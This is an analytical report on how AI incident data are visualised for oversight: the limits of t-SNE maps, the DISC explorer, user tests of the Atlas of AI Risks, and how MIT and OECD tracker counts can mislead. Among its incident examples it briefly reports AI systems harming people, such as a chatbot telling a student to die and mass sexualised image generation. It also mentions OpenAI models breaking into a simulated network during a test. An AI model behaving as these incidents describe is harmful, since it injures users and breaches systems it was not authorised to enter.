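The map's axes have no meaning because t-SNE uses only the distances between dots. Rotating or flipping the map would not change the divergence that t-SNE minimises. On a chart made with principal component analysis, by contrast, the loadings give each axis a definite meaning.

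Officials who set priorities are probably the most likely to make these mistakes. An official might see a large group of incidents about harmful chatbot conversations on one side of the map and a smaller group about video recommendations for teenagers on the other, then assign them to separate teams and give the first more staff. Neither the area the groups cover nor the distance between them justifies those decisions. An investigator looking for precedents is at less risk, because she only needs the dots closest to a new incident, which are the most reliable part of the map, and clicking on them quickly shows whether they are relevant.

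### Proofs and experiments on misleading maps

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg and colleagues, 2016) gave an early warning about t-SNE maps. Jeon and colleagues summarise its main points as being that distances between clusters lack meaning and that the choice of settings can greatly change the map. It also warns that clusters can appear even when the data are random, a problem *t-viSNE* (2020) discusses.

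Chari and Pachter (2023) tested t-SNE and UMAP on gene activity data from single cells, which researchers often display in such maps. Bergam and colleagues report that the study found high distortion and frequent errors about both neighbours and clusters. The methods were the same, but the data were not text, so the errors may differ in size for incident reports.

Bergam and colleagues prove that a clear cluster on the map doesn't show how separate the cluster is in the data. The invented table of three incidents shows why. If we add 100 to each squared distance, the distances from the first incident change from 1, 2 and 3 to about 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. Incident M was three times as far away as K and is now only 4 per cent farther. The probabilities are still 81, 18 and 1 per cent, because adding 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same amount. If every pair in a data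 set changes in this way, t-SNE produces exactly the same maps.

They demonstrated this with real data on 2,638 cells. They used it to make an "impostor" data set with much weaker clusters, and the two data sets' maps were almost indistinguishable. But the impostor kept the order of the distances, so each cell still had the same nearest neighbour. This is a good reason to trust close neighbours on a map more than gaps.

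Conversely, nearly identical data can produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the distances by no more than about 1 per cent, and got very different maps. They chose the changes to have this effect, but they also point out that many data sets with a large number of variables have nearly equal distances throughout, which makes maps of them unstable. An analyst at the database could check for this by comparing an incident's distances to its nearest and farthest neighbours.

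In another demonstration, adding a single point at the average of the data destroyed two clearly visible clusters. An ordinary new incident is unlikely to fall exactly at the average, though averaging many varied reports would tend to move an incident towards it. If the database recalculates its map as it grows, a cluster may look different after an official cites it, so she should keep a dated copy of the map.

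The evidence on outliers is mixed. Jeon and colleagues list spotting outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, mainly because of a user study by Xia and colleagues. But Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point much farther away than all the rest, and in their experiments remote points often ended up inside ordinary clusters. These findings are compatible because a t-SNE map may help people decide whether a dot belongs to a group more often than other maps do, and still hide the most extreme cases. This is a serious weakness for oversight, since a completely new kind of failure is an extreme case and could appear among familiar incidents.

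Xia's study is also the most direct evidence on how people read such maps, and it measured their performance on tasks instead of asking whether they understood. According to Jeon and colleagues, participants identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared density and the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as principal component analysis. The study supports the division between safe and unsafe readings, but because it compares methods with one another, it does not establish that officials would read a map of incident reports well with any of them.

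### How often specialists misuse these maps

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive displays for exploring data. They grouped the papers' uses of maps into seven tasks. Based on earlier research, they judged that t-SNE and UMAP suit three of the tasks (finding neighbours, clusters and outliers) but not the other four, which involve distances, density or how well classes separate. t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31, and papers often used each method for the unsuitable tasks. Of the 136 papers, 44 per cent did not explain their choice of method.

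The pattern was similar when the reviewers left out papers published before 2016 and before 2019, the years in which influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared. Specialists were still making the mistakes years after the guides had clearly warned against them. Several of the 12 interviewed researchers who use such maps regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", so they had little reason to defend their choice. A "misuse" in the review means that the method did not suit the task, but the paper's conclusion may still be true.

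Other reviews had largely similar findings. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) examined visualisation tools for machine learning and found projections like t-SNE in about 31 per cent of the papers, but only two papers seemed to acknowledge the limits of these projections. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), however, found that simple methods such as principal component analysis were much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business. Misuse of t-SNE and UMAP may therefore be less widespread outside visual analytics.

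Jeon and colleagues suggest, somewhat reluctantly, that software should choose the method and settings to suit the reader's task. They worry that this would give analysts less control and less reason to learn. Officials would lose little, because they rarely choose a projection themselves. But the software would still need to be told the task, and some people use a public map to find a precedent while others use it to compare whole groups.

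### Maps for search and hypotheses

The best defence of the spatial view is that it is for finding incidents, and inaccurate distances on the map do little harm to someone who only wants to know what to read next. Schwartz calls the discoverability of incidents a key function of the database. A map can group incidents that no category connects, while a filter works only if somebody has already created the right category. Bergam and colleagues also cite mathematical support for this use, in proofs that t-SNE will show clusters when the data contain round, well-separated ones.

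For a simple search, a ranked list gives less distorted results than the map. The tool that Broce and colleagues built takes any text and returns the most similar incidents by comparing the full embeddings, without flattening them onto a map. It is the better starting point for an investigator with one incident in hand. The map is more useful to someone who has no particular incident in mind and wants to see what kinds the database contains.

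The other objection is that people can easily treat hypotheses from a map as findings. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that people often use such maps both to explore data and to confirm conclusions, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises users never to take insights from exploring data with UMAP at face value, and to validate them by experiment.

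Suppose an official notices 30 dots close together, many of them about public bodies' chatbots. She should read the records first, because the dots may be close together only because local newspapers use similar vocabulary. If a pattern remains, she can state it as a testable claim, such as "most of these chatbots gave people a wrong deadline". She should then search the whole database for chatbots run by public bodies, including those elsewhere on the map, and count how many gave a wrong deadline. A count of only the 30 dots would partly reflect how the map grouped them.

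Some checks need a specialist, who can look up the 30 incidents in the original embedding to see whether they are one another's nearest neighbours, and redraw the map with several perplexities and starting positions to see whether the group still appears. The specialist can also map random data of the same size, to show how convincing a meaningless cluster can look. Tools such as *t-viSNE*, an interactive program for assessing t-SNE maps, can make this work easier. The program's developers report promising results from a user study. A group that fails these checks could still contain useful precedents, but the official should not present it as a category of harm.

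Even if one group passes, there may be others that the map does not show. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2021), who found real data sets with good clusters that t-SNE did not show faithfully, even after reasonable adjustment of the settings.

### The DISC explorer's dated layout

The position of a dot can also have a meaning that readers know in advance, such as a date. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, including the AI Incident Database, with the risks that companies disclose to investors in US Securities and Exchange Commission filings. They published the results as the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC). Its online explorer places each incident by month, with later ones further to the right.

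Two incidents from November 2024 show how the layout affects which incidents appear close together. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 per cent. Both incidents belong under the same month in the DISC explorer. A map of similar texts would probably place them far apart, since the reports have little in common except the company, but nobody could say what the distance measured.

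The month is easy to understand but not always exact. Allmendinger and colleagues use the date when the harm began if the records give one, and otherwise the date under which the database lists the incident. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them, 1,036 have a starting date and 865 have only a listing date. Almost half could therefore be placed later than the harm began. Solid dots for starting dates and hollow dots for listing dates would show the difference. Allmendinger and colleagues checked that their own results hold with either kind of date.

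They also decided against text similarity when they matched incidents to filings. A company that warns of a risk in advance can name only the kind of harm, so similar wording would not show whether it had disclosed that kind. Instead, a language model gave each incident and each relevant passage one of 24 risk types from a published list. Each of the 1,901 incidents then fell into one of four categories:

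| Category | Did the company disclose the risk type before the incident? | Did it do so afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 |
| Missed | No | No | 950 |

The Gemini incident counts as covered and the Turkish one as missed. These labels can be wrong too, but the model had to give a quotation and an explanation for every label on an incident, so a reader who disputes one can check the quotation against the definition. On 100 incidents, the model agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa of 0.92). A dot's place on the spatial view is harder to check, because the only evidence for it is a long list of numbers, none of which has a plain meaning on its own.

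An official who wants to know what happened in the months before a company's filing needs the dated layout, but that layout separates similar incidents that happened years apart. An investigator checking whether a failure has happened before would still do better with the database's list of similar incidents.

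## The Atlas of AI Risks and its test with 140 people

The AI Incident Database's map leaves readers to decide which dots to look at. The Atlas of AI Risks, a website from Nokia Bell Labs, has a similar map but introduces it with a guided story. Bogucka and colleagues built it for ordinary people with an interest in technology. They cite a survey of 390 AI auditing tools, only two of which were designed to explain risks to such people. Many overseers lack technical training, so the Atlas could also help them. Its designers compared it with another display in an experiment, while the makers of the Systemic Risk Index and of Amsterdam's model overview report no such experiment.

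### What 40 people asked for

Bogucka and colleagues began with a formative study to guide the design before building it. They asked 40 people in the United States to write to regulators about facial recognition, requesting a ban on some uses or wider adoption of others. Together the participants thought of 22 uses, 18 risks, 8 benefits and 9 mitigations (steps that make a risk smaller). Most of the uses were high-risk, such as identifying suspects.

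The participants then looked at a list of 30 uses and explained how a tool should present the risks. Their answers produced six design requirements:

| Requirement | How the Atlas tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| Many uses | 138 uses of facial recognition |
| A balanced assessment of each use | One card with benefits, risks and mitigations |
| A clear structure | Groups by similarity, risk level and field |
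| Less complexity | A story in steps, with details on request |
| Broad appeal | Everyday examples in plain language |
| Engaging exploration | Search, filters and a counter of the uses a reader has opened |

Finally, the participants compared three designs: a dashboard, a guided narrative and a simulation with drop-down menus. Of the 40, 22 preferred the narrative because it broke the material into manageable pieces and held their attention. But participants worried that a story might limit their freedom to explore, and might be biased if it dwelt too much on risks or benefits.

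### A story that ends in free exploration

Narrative visualisation combines a story with graphics, often interactive ones. *Sea of Genes* (2019), a paper about a museum display, describes two extremes: author-driven designs, in which everyone follows the same sequence, and reader-driven designs, in which people choose what to look at and in what order. The Atlas starts with an author-driven story and then lets people explore freely. Designers call this structure a martini glass, with the story as the narrow stem and the exploration as the wide bowl.

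The story has five steps:

1. It explains how facial recognition works and introduces the 138 uses, with a dot for each.
2. It highlights everyday uses, such as unlocking a phone, which make up nearly half the dots.
3. The dots move into separate groups for unacceptable, high and low risk.
4. It explains what the uses in each group have in common, and colours the dots to make the point that any use can cause harm despite regulation.
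5. It opens a dashboard in which readers can search, filter and click on whatever they like.

The dots are first arranged by how similar their descriptions are, so the distances between them have the same limits as on the incident database's map. Splitting the dots by risk level gives readers a comparison with a clear meaning, with 10 uses at the unacceptable level, 66 at high risk and 62 at limited or low risk. These levels come from the EU's AI Act and determine which legal rules apply, so they are not estimates of how often a use causes harm.

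Like the Systemic Risk Index, the Atlas discloses information gradually, showing a little at first and more when the reader asks. Holding the cursor over a dot brings up a picture, a short description and the risk level. Clicking it opens the full card, where tick boxes mark who each benefit and risk affects. An official who never clicks will see that a use is "high risk" but won't learn what the risks are.

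### The 138 uses and their reviewers

The participants' 22 uses were too few for a map, so Bogucka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for 138 more, three in each of 46 fields. They then asked it for the risks, benefits and mitigations of each use. An image model drew the pictures, and the team replaced 12 of them because of problems such as cultural errors or insensitive gender roles.

Each dot stands for one use of facial recognition, however common that use is. Unlocking a phone, which people do constantly, gets one dot, and so does a farming use that may never exist. This weakens Bogucka and colleagues' suggestion that the dots help people understand the overall probability of risks from facial recognition. About 7 per cent of the dots are at the unacceptable level, but that share reflects the request for three uses per field, not how common such uses are. The team judged that 91 of the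 uses already existed, 39 were on the way and 8 were unlikely, but the card, as the paper describes it, doesn't show which are which.

Two of the authors and six colleagues from their company checked the generated lists, with three reviewers for each use. They rated 93 per cent of the risks, 95 per cent of the mitigations and 82 per cent of the benefits as correct. It is unclear from the paper whether they reviewed 46 uses each or 46 in all. If it was 46 in all, nobody rated the lists for two thirds of the uses on the map.

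The reviewers' agreement looks much worse here than it does from those percentages. The paper measures it by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than between the reviewers. The correlation was 0.25 for risks, 0.23 for mitigations and 0.47 for benefits, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Approval can be high even when the correlation between reviewers' ratings is low. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 risks and each rejects a different 7. They agree on the other 86, but the correlation is very low because they never reject the same risk. The 93 per cent is therefore a fair summary of how much the reviewers accepted, but the ratings are a poor guide to which risks an official should distrust.

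"Correct" also meant only that reviewers judged a risk realistic and likely to occur. They marked the items they would remove, so a list could pass even if it left out the most serious risk.

### The experiment with 140 people

For the main test, Bogucka and colleagues recruited 140 people in the US who were interested in technology. As a group, they matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each person first wrote an email asking policymakers to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others. Then 70 people, chosen at random, received the Atlas, the other 70 received a baseline, and everyone wrote a second email.

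The baseline imitated the AI Incident Database's map, with pop-ups containing descriptions and news articles. It had no story and no cards.

| Measure | Atlas | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the tool helped them understand both risks and benefits | 53% | 32% |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 68 | 50 |
| Visual appeal | Higher on all three scales | Lower on all three scales |
| Time spent exploring | Longer | Shorter |

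The gap of 21 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with 70 people in each group, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 37 points. Nearly half of those who used the Atlas did not agree that it helped them understand both sides.

The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements about how easy a product is to use. Someone who chose the middle answer for every statement would give a product a score of 50, which was the baseline's average. Products tested with this scale average about 68. The Atlas was therefore much easier to use than the baseline, but not exceptionally easy.

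### Several changes at once

Because the experiment assigned participants to tools at random, it is good evidence that the Atlas as a whole caused the better ratings. It does not show which feature was responsible, or whether the story contributed at all. The Atlas had a story, cards, pictures, a split by risk and a more attractive design, all of which the baseline lacked.

The two tools also differed in content. The Atlas listed benefits, risks and mitigations side by side, while baseline users had to gather them from descriptions and articles. This gave the Atlas an advantage on the question of whether a tool helped people understand both risks and benefits. A plain table with the same lists might have done just as well.

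Most of the measures were opinions, including the 53 per cent, which is self-reported understanding. Nobody had to answer factual questions, such as which risks applied to a particular use. Information is Beautiful Awards' *Atlas of AI Risks by Nokia Bell Labs*, the tool's entry in a design competition, claims that the study ensured the Atlas was "accurately conveying risks and benefits", but the study did not measure that.

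Bogucka and colleagues interpret the longer viewing time as a sign of interest. It could also mean that people needed longer to get through the story or find what they wanted. An inspector with twenty systems to review might consider the extra time a drawback.

The emails could have provided better evidence, since everyone wrote one before seeing a tool and one after. Counting the correct risks and benefits in each email could show whose improved more, but the paper reports no such scores.

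*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same team, compared a one-page card with a longer report on the same subjects. Its 235 participants included 65 compliance experts, whose work is much closer to oversight. Each person used a card for one system and a report for another, and wrote an email recommending or opposing each system. Two of the authors then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

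The compliance experts' emails averaged 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report. The experts also finished faster with the card, in about seven and a half minutes instead of ten, which the team counted as an advantage here. Only 58 per cent of them preferred the card, so their preferences alone would have understated how much it helped. This suggests that good cards, even without a story, could account for part of the Atlas's success.

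However, emails were rated higher if they covered matters such as risks and mitigations, which the card sets out under headings. The ratings did not measure whether a recommendation was right. One compliance expert preferred the report because its detail allowed a more thorough analysis, a benefit the ratings might not capture.

### Real events and possible uses

An overseer would probably be more interested in the later version of the Atlas, which Bogucka and colleagues built from the AI Incident Database. They took 649 incident descriptions, used a language model to infer an AI use that could have caused each incident, and merged similar uses to get 379. The model then wrote the risks, benefits and mitigations for each card, and the paper includes no ratings of how correct this material is.

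The merging makes the number of dots misleading in a new way. The dot for operating autonomous vehicles stands for 53 incidents with robotaxis and delivery vehicles, while another may stand for a single incident. An official who looks for the areas with the most dots would therefore find those with the most varied uses, not necessarily the most incidents.

Describing a use instead of an event can also make the event sound milder. According to one incident record, YouTube's recommendation algorithms exposed children to disturbing videos. The Atlas lists the purpose of the corresponding use as "recommending suitable videos for children", which is presumably what YouTube intended but the opposite of what happened.

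*The Atlas of AI Incidents in Mobile Computing* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to 54 uses of AI on phones and other mobile devices, all derived from incidents. The story is one step shorter. Each card describes the real incident and adds benefits that the use could have if people developed it responsibly. Readers are therefore comparing a documented harm with a hoped-for benefit, so the evidence for the harm is much stronger despite the balanced layout.

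A card like this can contain a reported event, a model-generated guess about the AI use behind it, and risks that nobody has observed. If they all appear in the same type and boxes, a hurried reader could easily cite a possible risk as a real event, or dismiss a real incident as hypothetical. Neither paper tested for this confusion, so nobody knows how common it is. Designers could reduce the danger with little effort by labelling each item "reported in the news" or "possible, written by an AI model", and linking every reported event to its incident record.

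The mobile atlas ends with a prompt to explore the low-risk uses and discover that they can cause harm too. Its example is TikTok's recommendation feed, which is generally in the low-risk category but spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Of the 54 uses on the map, 29 are low-risk, which supports that point. But the team chose only uses that had led to an incident, so the map leaves out low-risk uses that caused no trouble. An official therefore cannot use it to judge how dangerous low-risk uses are in general. The paper reports no user test.

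### Guidance and steering

The case for a guided story is that people often miss what matters in a chart. Shao, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data Storytelling in Data Visualisation* by asking 103 people factual questions about three ordinary charts and three "data stories", which had explanatory titles, notes and highlighted data. The median score, corrected for guessing, was 0.89 with the stories and 0.67 with the ordinary charts, although people were no faster overall. The stories helped people with low and high visualisation literacy about equally.

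This is better evidence for guidance than the Atlas experiment offers, because the questions had right answers. But Shao and colleagues matched their questions to what the stories highlighted, so the result shows that people learn what an author points out. It doesn't show whether this makes them overlook other things. One participant avoided relying on the notes because there was no way to know whether they matched the data.

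Context can also please people without making them more accurate. In *Narratives in Crowdsourced Evaluation of Visualizations*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic gave online workers chart-reading tasks with and without a background story. The stories may have lowered accuracy. Telling people what the data represented increased their attention and had some subjective benefits, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved accuracy. A similar effect could explain part of the Atlas's higher ratings.

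Some research also supports the participants who worried about bias. In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios give two titles for the same data on Syrian refugees. The first states that the United States accepted a lower percentage than the UK, Spain, Finland and Australia. The second states that it accepted more refugees than the UK, Italy, Russia and Finland combined. Both can be true, because the first uses refugees as a share of the population and the second uses their number. In a later experiment, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) found that people's memory of a chart's message matched the title more often than the chart, though most of them considered the chart impartial.

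The Atlas has a message of this kind in its fourth step, before readers have opened any cards. The message is that all uses can cause harm. This is defensible, since a low-risk label can make people complacent. But it would have been equally accurate to point out that nearly half the uses are limited or low risk. The competition entry describes the tool as helping the public "push back against AI's growing influence", an aim that suits a campaign better than an approval decision.

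Free exploration afterwards should let readers correct a one-sided introduction, if they do explore. *Storytelling in Information Visualizations* reports three experiments on a news site and a gallery website in which an introductory story did not seem to make people explore more. Unlike the Atlas's participants, visitors to those sites had no task to complete, so an official with a decision to make might well explore further than those visitors did.

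A story seems less likely to change readers' basic opinions. Liem, Perin and Wood (2020), in *Structure and Empathy in Visual Data Storytelling*, ran two studies of 300 people each and found that visual stories affected attitudes to immigration less than they had expected. In the Atlas experiment, 20 comments concerned people with firm views on facial recognition, whom the tool did not help with their task. A story probably has more influence on what people notice and remember, which matters when an official is choosing which systems to investigate.

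A sensible compromise is to use the guided part to teach people how to read the display, including what one dot stands for, what the legal levels mean and which text a language model wrote. Conclusions such as "all uses can cause harm" could come afterwards, attributed to whoever reached them. Experienced staff should also be able to skip the guided part.

### A test that would separate the effects

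A better experiment would give everyone the same facts and vary only two features. Half the participants would start with the story and half would go straight to the dashboard. Within each half, some would see cards and the others the same text as a plain list. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the story from that of the cards.

The participants should be people such as inspectors, procurement officers and auditors. They would answer questions with right answers, including some that the display cannot answer:

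| Question | Right answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Has this use already led to the risk listed on its card? | Only if the card links to a report of it | Treating a possible risk as an event |
| Which field has had the most incidents? | The dots do not show this | Counting dots as incidents |
| Does "low risk" mean that harm is rare? | No, it is a legal category | Reading the label as a probability |

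Half the factual questions should cover points the story highlights, and half should cover equally important points it leaves out. If people who saw the story did better on the highlighted points and no worse on the omitted ones, the guidance would be a clear gain. If they did worse on the omitted points, the story would have drawn their attention away from those points.

The researchers should also ask participants to approve or reject several uses under a written rule, so that each decision has a right answer. Repeating some of the questions a week later, without the display, would test what people remember.

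If 60 per cent of people without the story answered a key question correctly and 75 per cent of those with it did, detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 150 people in each condition. Each of these 300 people could also take part in the comparison of cards with lists. That is roughly twice as many as in the Atlas experiment, and officials are harder to recruit than online volunteers, so several agencies would probably have to run the test together.

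## Incident counts over time in the MIT and OECD trackers

Officials who set priorities usually want to know which harms are becoming more common. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, heard this consistently in interviews with people who work on AI risk in government institutes, companies, universities and civil society. A bar chart of incidents per year can't answer the question on its own. Its bars stand for events, unlike the dots in the Atlas, but they count only events that somebody reported, and that number can rise while the harm becomes rarer.

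Two public trackers publish charts of AI incident counts over time. One is the AI Incident Tracker from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research programme. The other is from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

### From news reports to bars

MIT's tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports submitted by the public and by specialists. A language model then classifies each incident in two steps, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). First it summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the incident to categories, such as the kind of risk and whether a person or an AI system caused it. Then it rates the severity of each harm, using only structured information about the harms because commentary in the original articles had led it to misclassify some incidents. The model also writes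 a short reason for each decision, which viewers can read by clicking through from a chart to a record.

The OECD collects news articles automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The larger model also labels the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model writes the title, summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It also decides whether the new event belongs with any of the ten existing records whose summaries are most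 similar.

| | MIT | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports submitted to the AI Incident Database | News articles collected by software |
| Who decides what gets in | The database's editors | Language models |
| Total | 1,600 incidents (18 November 2026) | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (2 December 2026) |

The OECD's total of 19,533 is about twelve times MIT's, although both trackers cover the whole world, because they differ in how they collect reports and what they count. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Its total includes both, so it greatly overstates the number of cases of harm. On 1 December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning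 that AI could make asset prices collapse. Three weeks earlier, the OECD had added a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components.

MIT and the OECD both warn readers about the limits of their trackers. On its tracker's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls trends only "indicative", partly because voluntary reports have sampling bias. The OECD accurately calls its tool a "media discourse monitor", but an official in a hurry could easily miss the implication that its counts reflect media coverage.

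### Filters, stacks and proportions

MIT's chart has one bar per year. Viewers can filter it by the kind of risk, the purpose of the AI system, whether the harm was intentional, and several other categories. They can also divide each bar into coloured segments, for example one for each kind of risk. They can hide incidents below a chosen severity, and click on a bar to see its incidents listed. The OECD offers similar filters, including country, sector, type of harm and the groups affected.

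MIT's chart can also show proportions instead of numbers, and these are easy to misread. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that incidents caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness made up a shrinking share of reports between 2021 and 2025, while the share of fraud and scams grew. A reader might conclude that AI systems had become more reliable. These invented figures show why that doesn't follow:

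| Kind of incident | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system | 40 | 60 |
| Fraud and scams | 10 | 150 |
| Other | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |
| Share caused by unreliable systems | 40% | 20% |

The share halves even though the number rises by half. The OECD's chart can also show incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. The OECD points out that this percentage has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. The fall is a useful correction to alarming headlines, but it is no evidence that AI has become safer, because the percentage would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI product launches and share prices.

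Another weakness of stacking is that each incident gets only one kind of risk, although many involve several. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026), which describes a newer MIT tool for the same data, acknowledges this limitation. If a chatbot leaks personal details and a fraudster uses them, the incident can count as a privacy failure or as fraud, but not both. The Navigator also lets users download its charts as images for reports and presentations, so a chart can easily reach a board meeting without the warnings on the website.

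### Why reports can double while the harm rate halves

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. A denominator is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, and without one a count of harms cannot become a rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = occasions of use × harm rate × chance of being reported

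Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in one year and two million times in the next. Meanwhile, its developer makes it safer, and journalists become more interested in its failures:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions of use | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being reported | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
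| Reports per million uses | 100 | 100 |

The reports double from 100 to 200, while the harm rate halves and the number of harmful events stays the same. An official looking at a yearly chart sees only the increase in reports, and would reasonably but wrongly think the chatbot had become more dangerous.

The last row shows that dividing reports by occasions of use isn't enough. The result is 100 per million in both years, which hides the improvement. Dividing removes the effect of growing use, but it leaves the harm rate multiplied by the chance that a harm is reported. To get the harm rate alone, an analyst also needs to know that chance, or at least have good reason to think it hasn't changed.

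For most applications, nobody knows even how often AI is used. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes is unknown. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), people do not agree on what to count. The denominator could be the number of files produced or the number of people who see them.

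Hospitals could measure several denominators for an incident rate, and the choice would affect the result. Santoro lists outputs of the AI system, decisions in which a clinician responds to its advice, and patient encounters in which it is active. If ten patients come to harm during 1,000 encounters that involve 5,000 such decisions and 200,000 outputs, the rate is 1 in 100 encounters, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 20,000 outputs. All three figures are correct, but a supplier would probably prefer to quote the lowest. Overseers should therefore check which denominator a rate uses.

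### What counts as one incident

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 4,743 reports between them. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58. The database groups reports by event, so an incident counts once however many articles cover it. A chart of incidents is therefore much less sensitive to publicity than a chart of articles would be.

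The OECD's software is meant to do the same, but it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A chatbot failure that leads to a lawsuit, a trial and a verdict could therefore appear as several events over the years.

Two of the tracker's records for 1 December 2026 appear to overlap. One describes an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks. The other combines attacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. If both refer to the same Canadian attack, the tracker has counted it twice. It has also labelled the second record an incident partly because of a test on a simulated network.

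A single record can also cover thousands of harms. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one incident in which Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok was producing an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour in January 2026, about four times the total number of incidents in MIT's tracker. Whether a recurring failure should count once or many times is listed as an open problem in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Until people agree on an answer, bars of the same height on a chart can represent very different amounts of harm.

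### Late entries and changes of method

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, 36 per cent more than the 109 that Atherton, one of its editors, counted in the previous three months. Many of these additions concern older events, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, so the increase does not necessarily mean that incidents became more frequent. At least 15 of the new entries are about Kosovo, because Atherton searched the local press there for incidents that foreign media had missed. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched. His search improved the database, but a chart by country would make AI harm look unusually common in Kosovo.

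Charts that use the date of the incident instead have the opposite problem. They make recent periods look too low because some incidents have not yet reached the database. Suppose 50 incidents happen every quarter, and 40 per cent reach the database in the same quarter, 30 per cent in the next, 20 per cent in the one after and the last 10 per cent in the one after that. At the end of the year, the chart shows 50, 45, 35 and 20 incidents for the four quarters, an apparent fall of 60 per cent even though the actual number stayed the same.

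Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, or estimating how many recent cases have yet to be reported. In the example, dividing the last quarter's 20 reports by the expected 40 per cent gives the true figure of 50. The correction works only if delays remain stable. If the editors had cleared a backlog and entered 60 per cent of the incidents promptly, the same calculation would turn 30 reports into an estimate of 75 instead of 50. Delays can also be long. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving vehicles.

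A tracker's rules also change. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning software with language models. It is applying the new method to earlier events as well, but until it finishes, bars before and after that date are not fully comparable. Under the older method, described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, an incident could be an event that caused only potential harm or a deviation from expected performance. The current definition requires actual harm and classifies potential harm as a hazard.

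MIT's tracker, which labels incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, has a similar discrepancy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an earlier version, lists 3 per cent of incidents as involving an "unacceptable" risk and 35 per cent a high one. A later page from the Initiative gives 5 and 26 per cent. The earlier figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, of which roughly 425 were high-risk. If the later percentages refer to about 1,600 incidents, about 415 are now high-risk, slightly fewer than before, although the database has gained some 400 incidents. It seems unlikely that hardly any of the new incidents were high-risk, so the model has probably reclassified some of the old ones. Neither page explains the change.

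### How accurate the classifiers are

In tests published by the OECD, 89 per cent of the incidents its older software identified were real (its precision), and the software found 90 per cent of all real incidents (its recall). It was much worse at describing incidents, scoring 76 for the severity of the harm, 67 for the groups affected and 57 for the type of harm on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. A chart stacked by type of harm would therefore have been far less reliable than the total. The OECD's description of its current method gives no equivalent test results.

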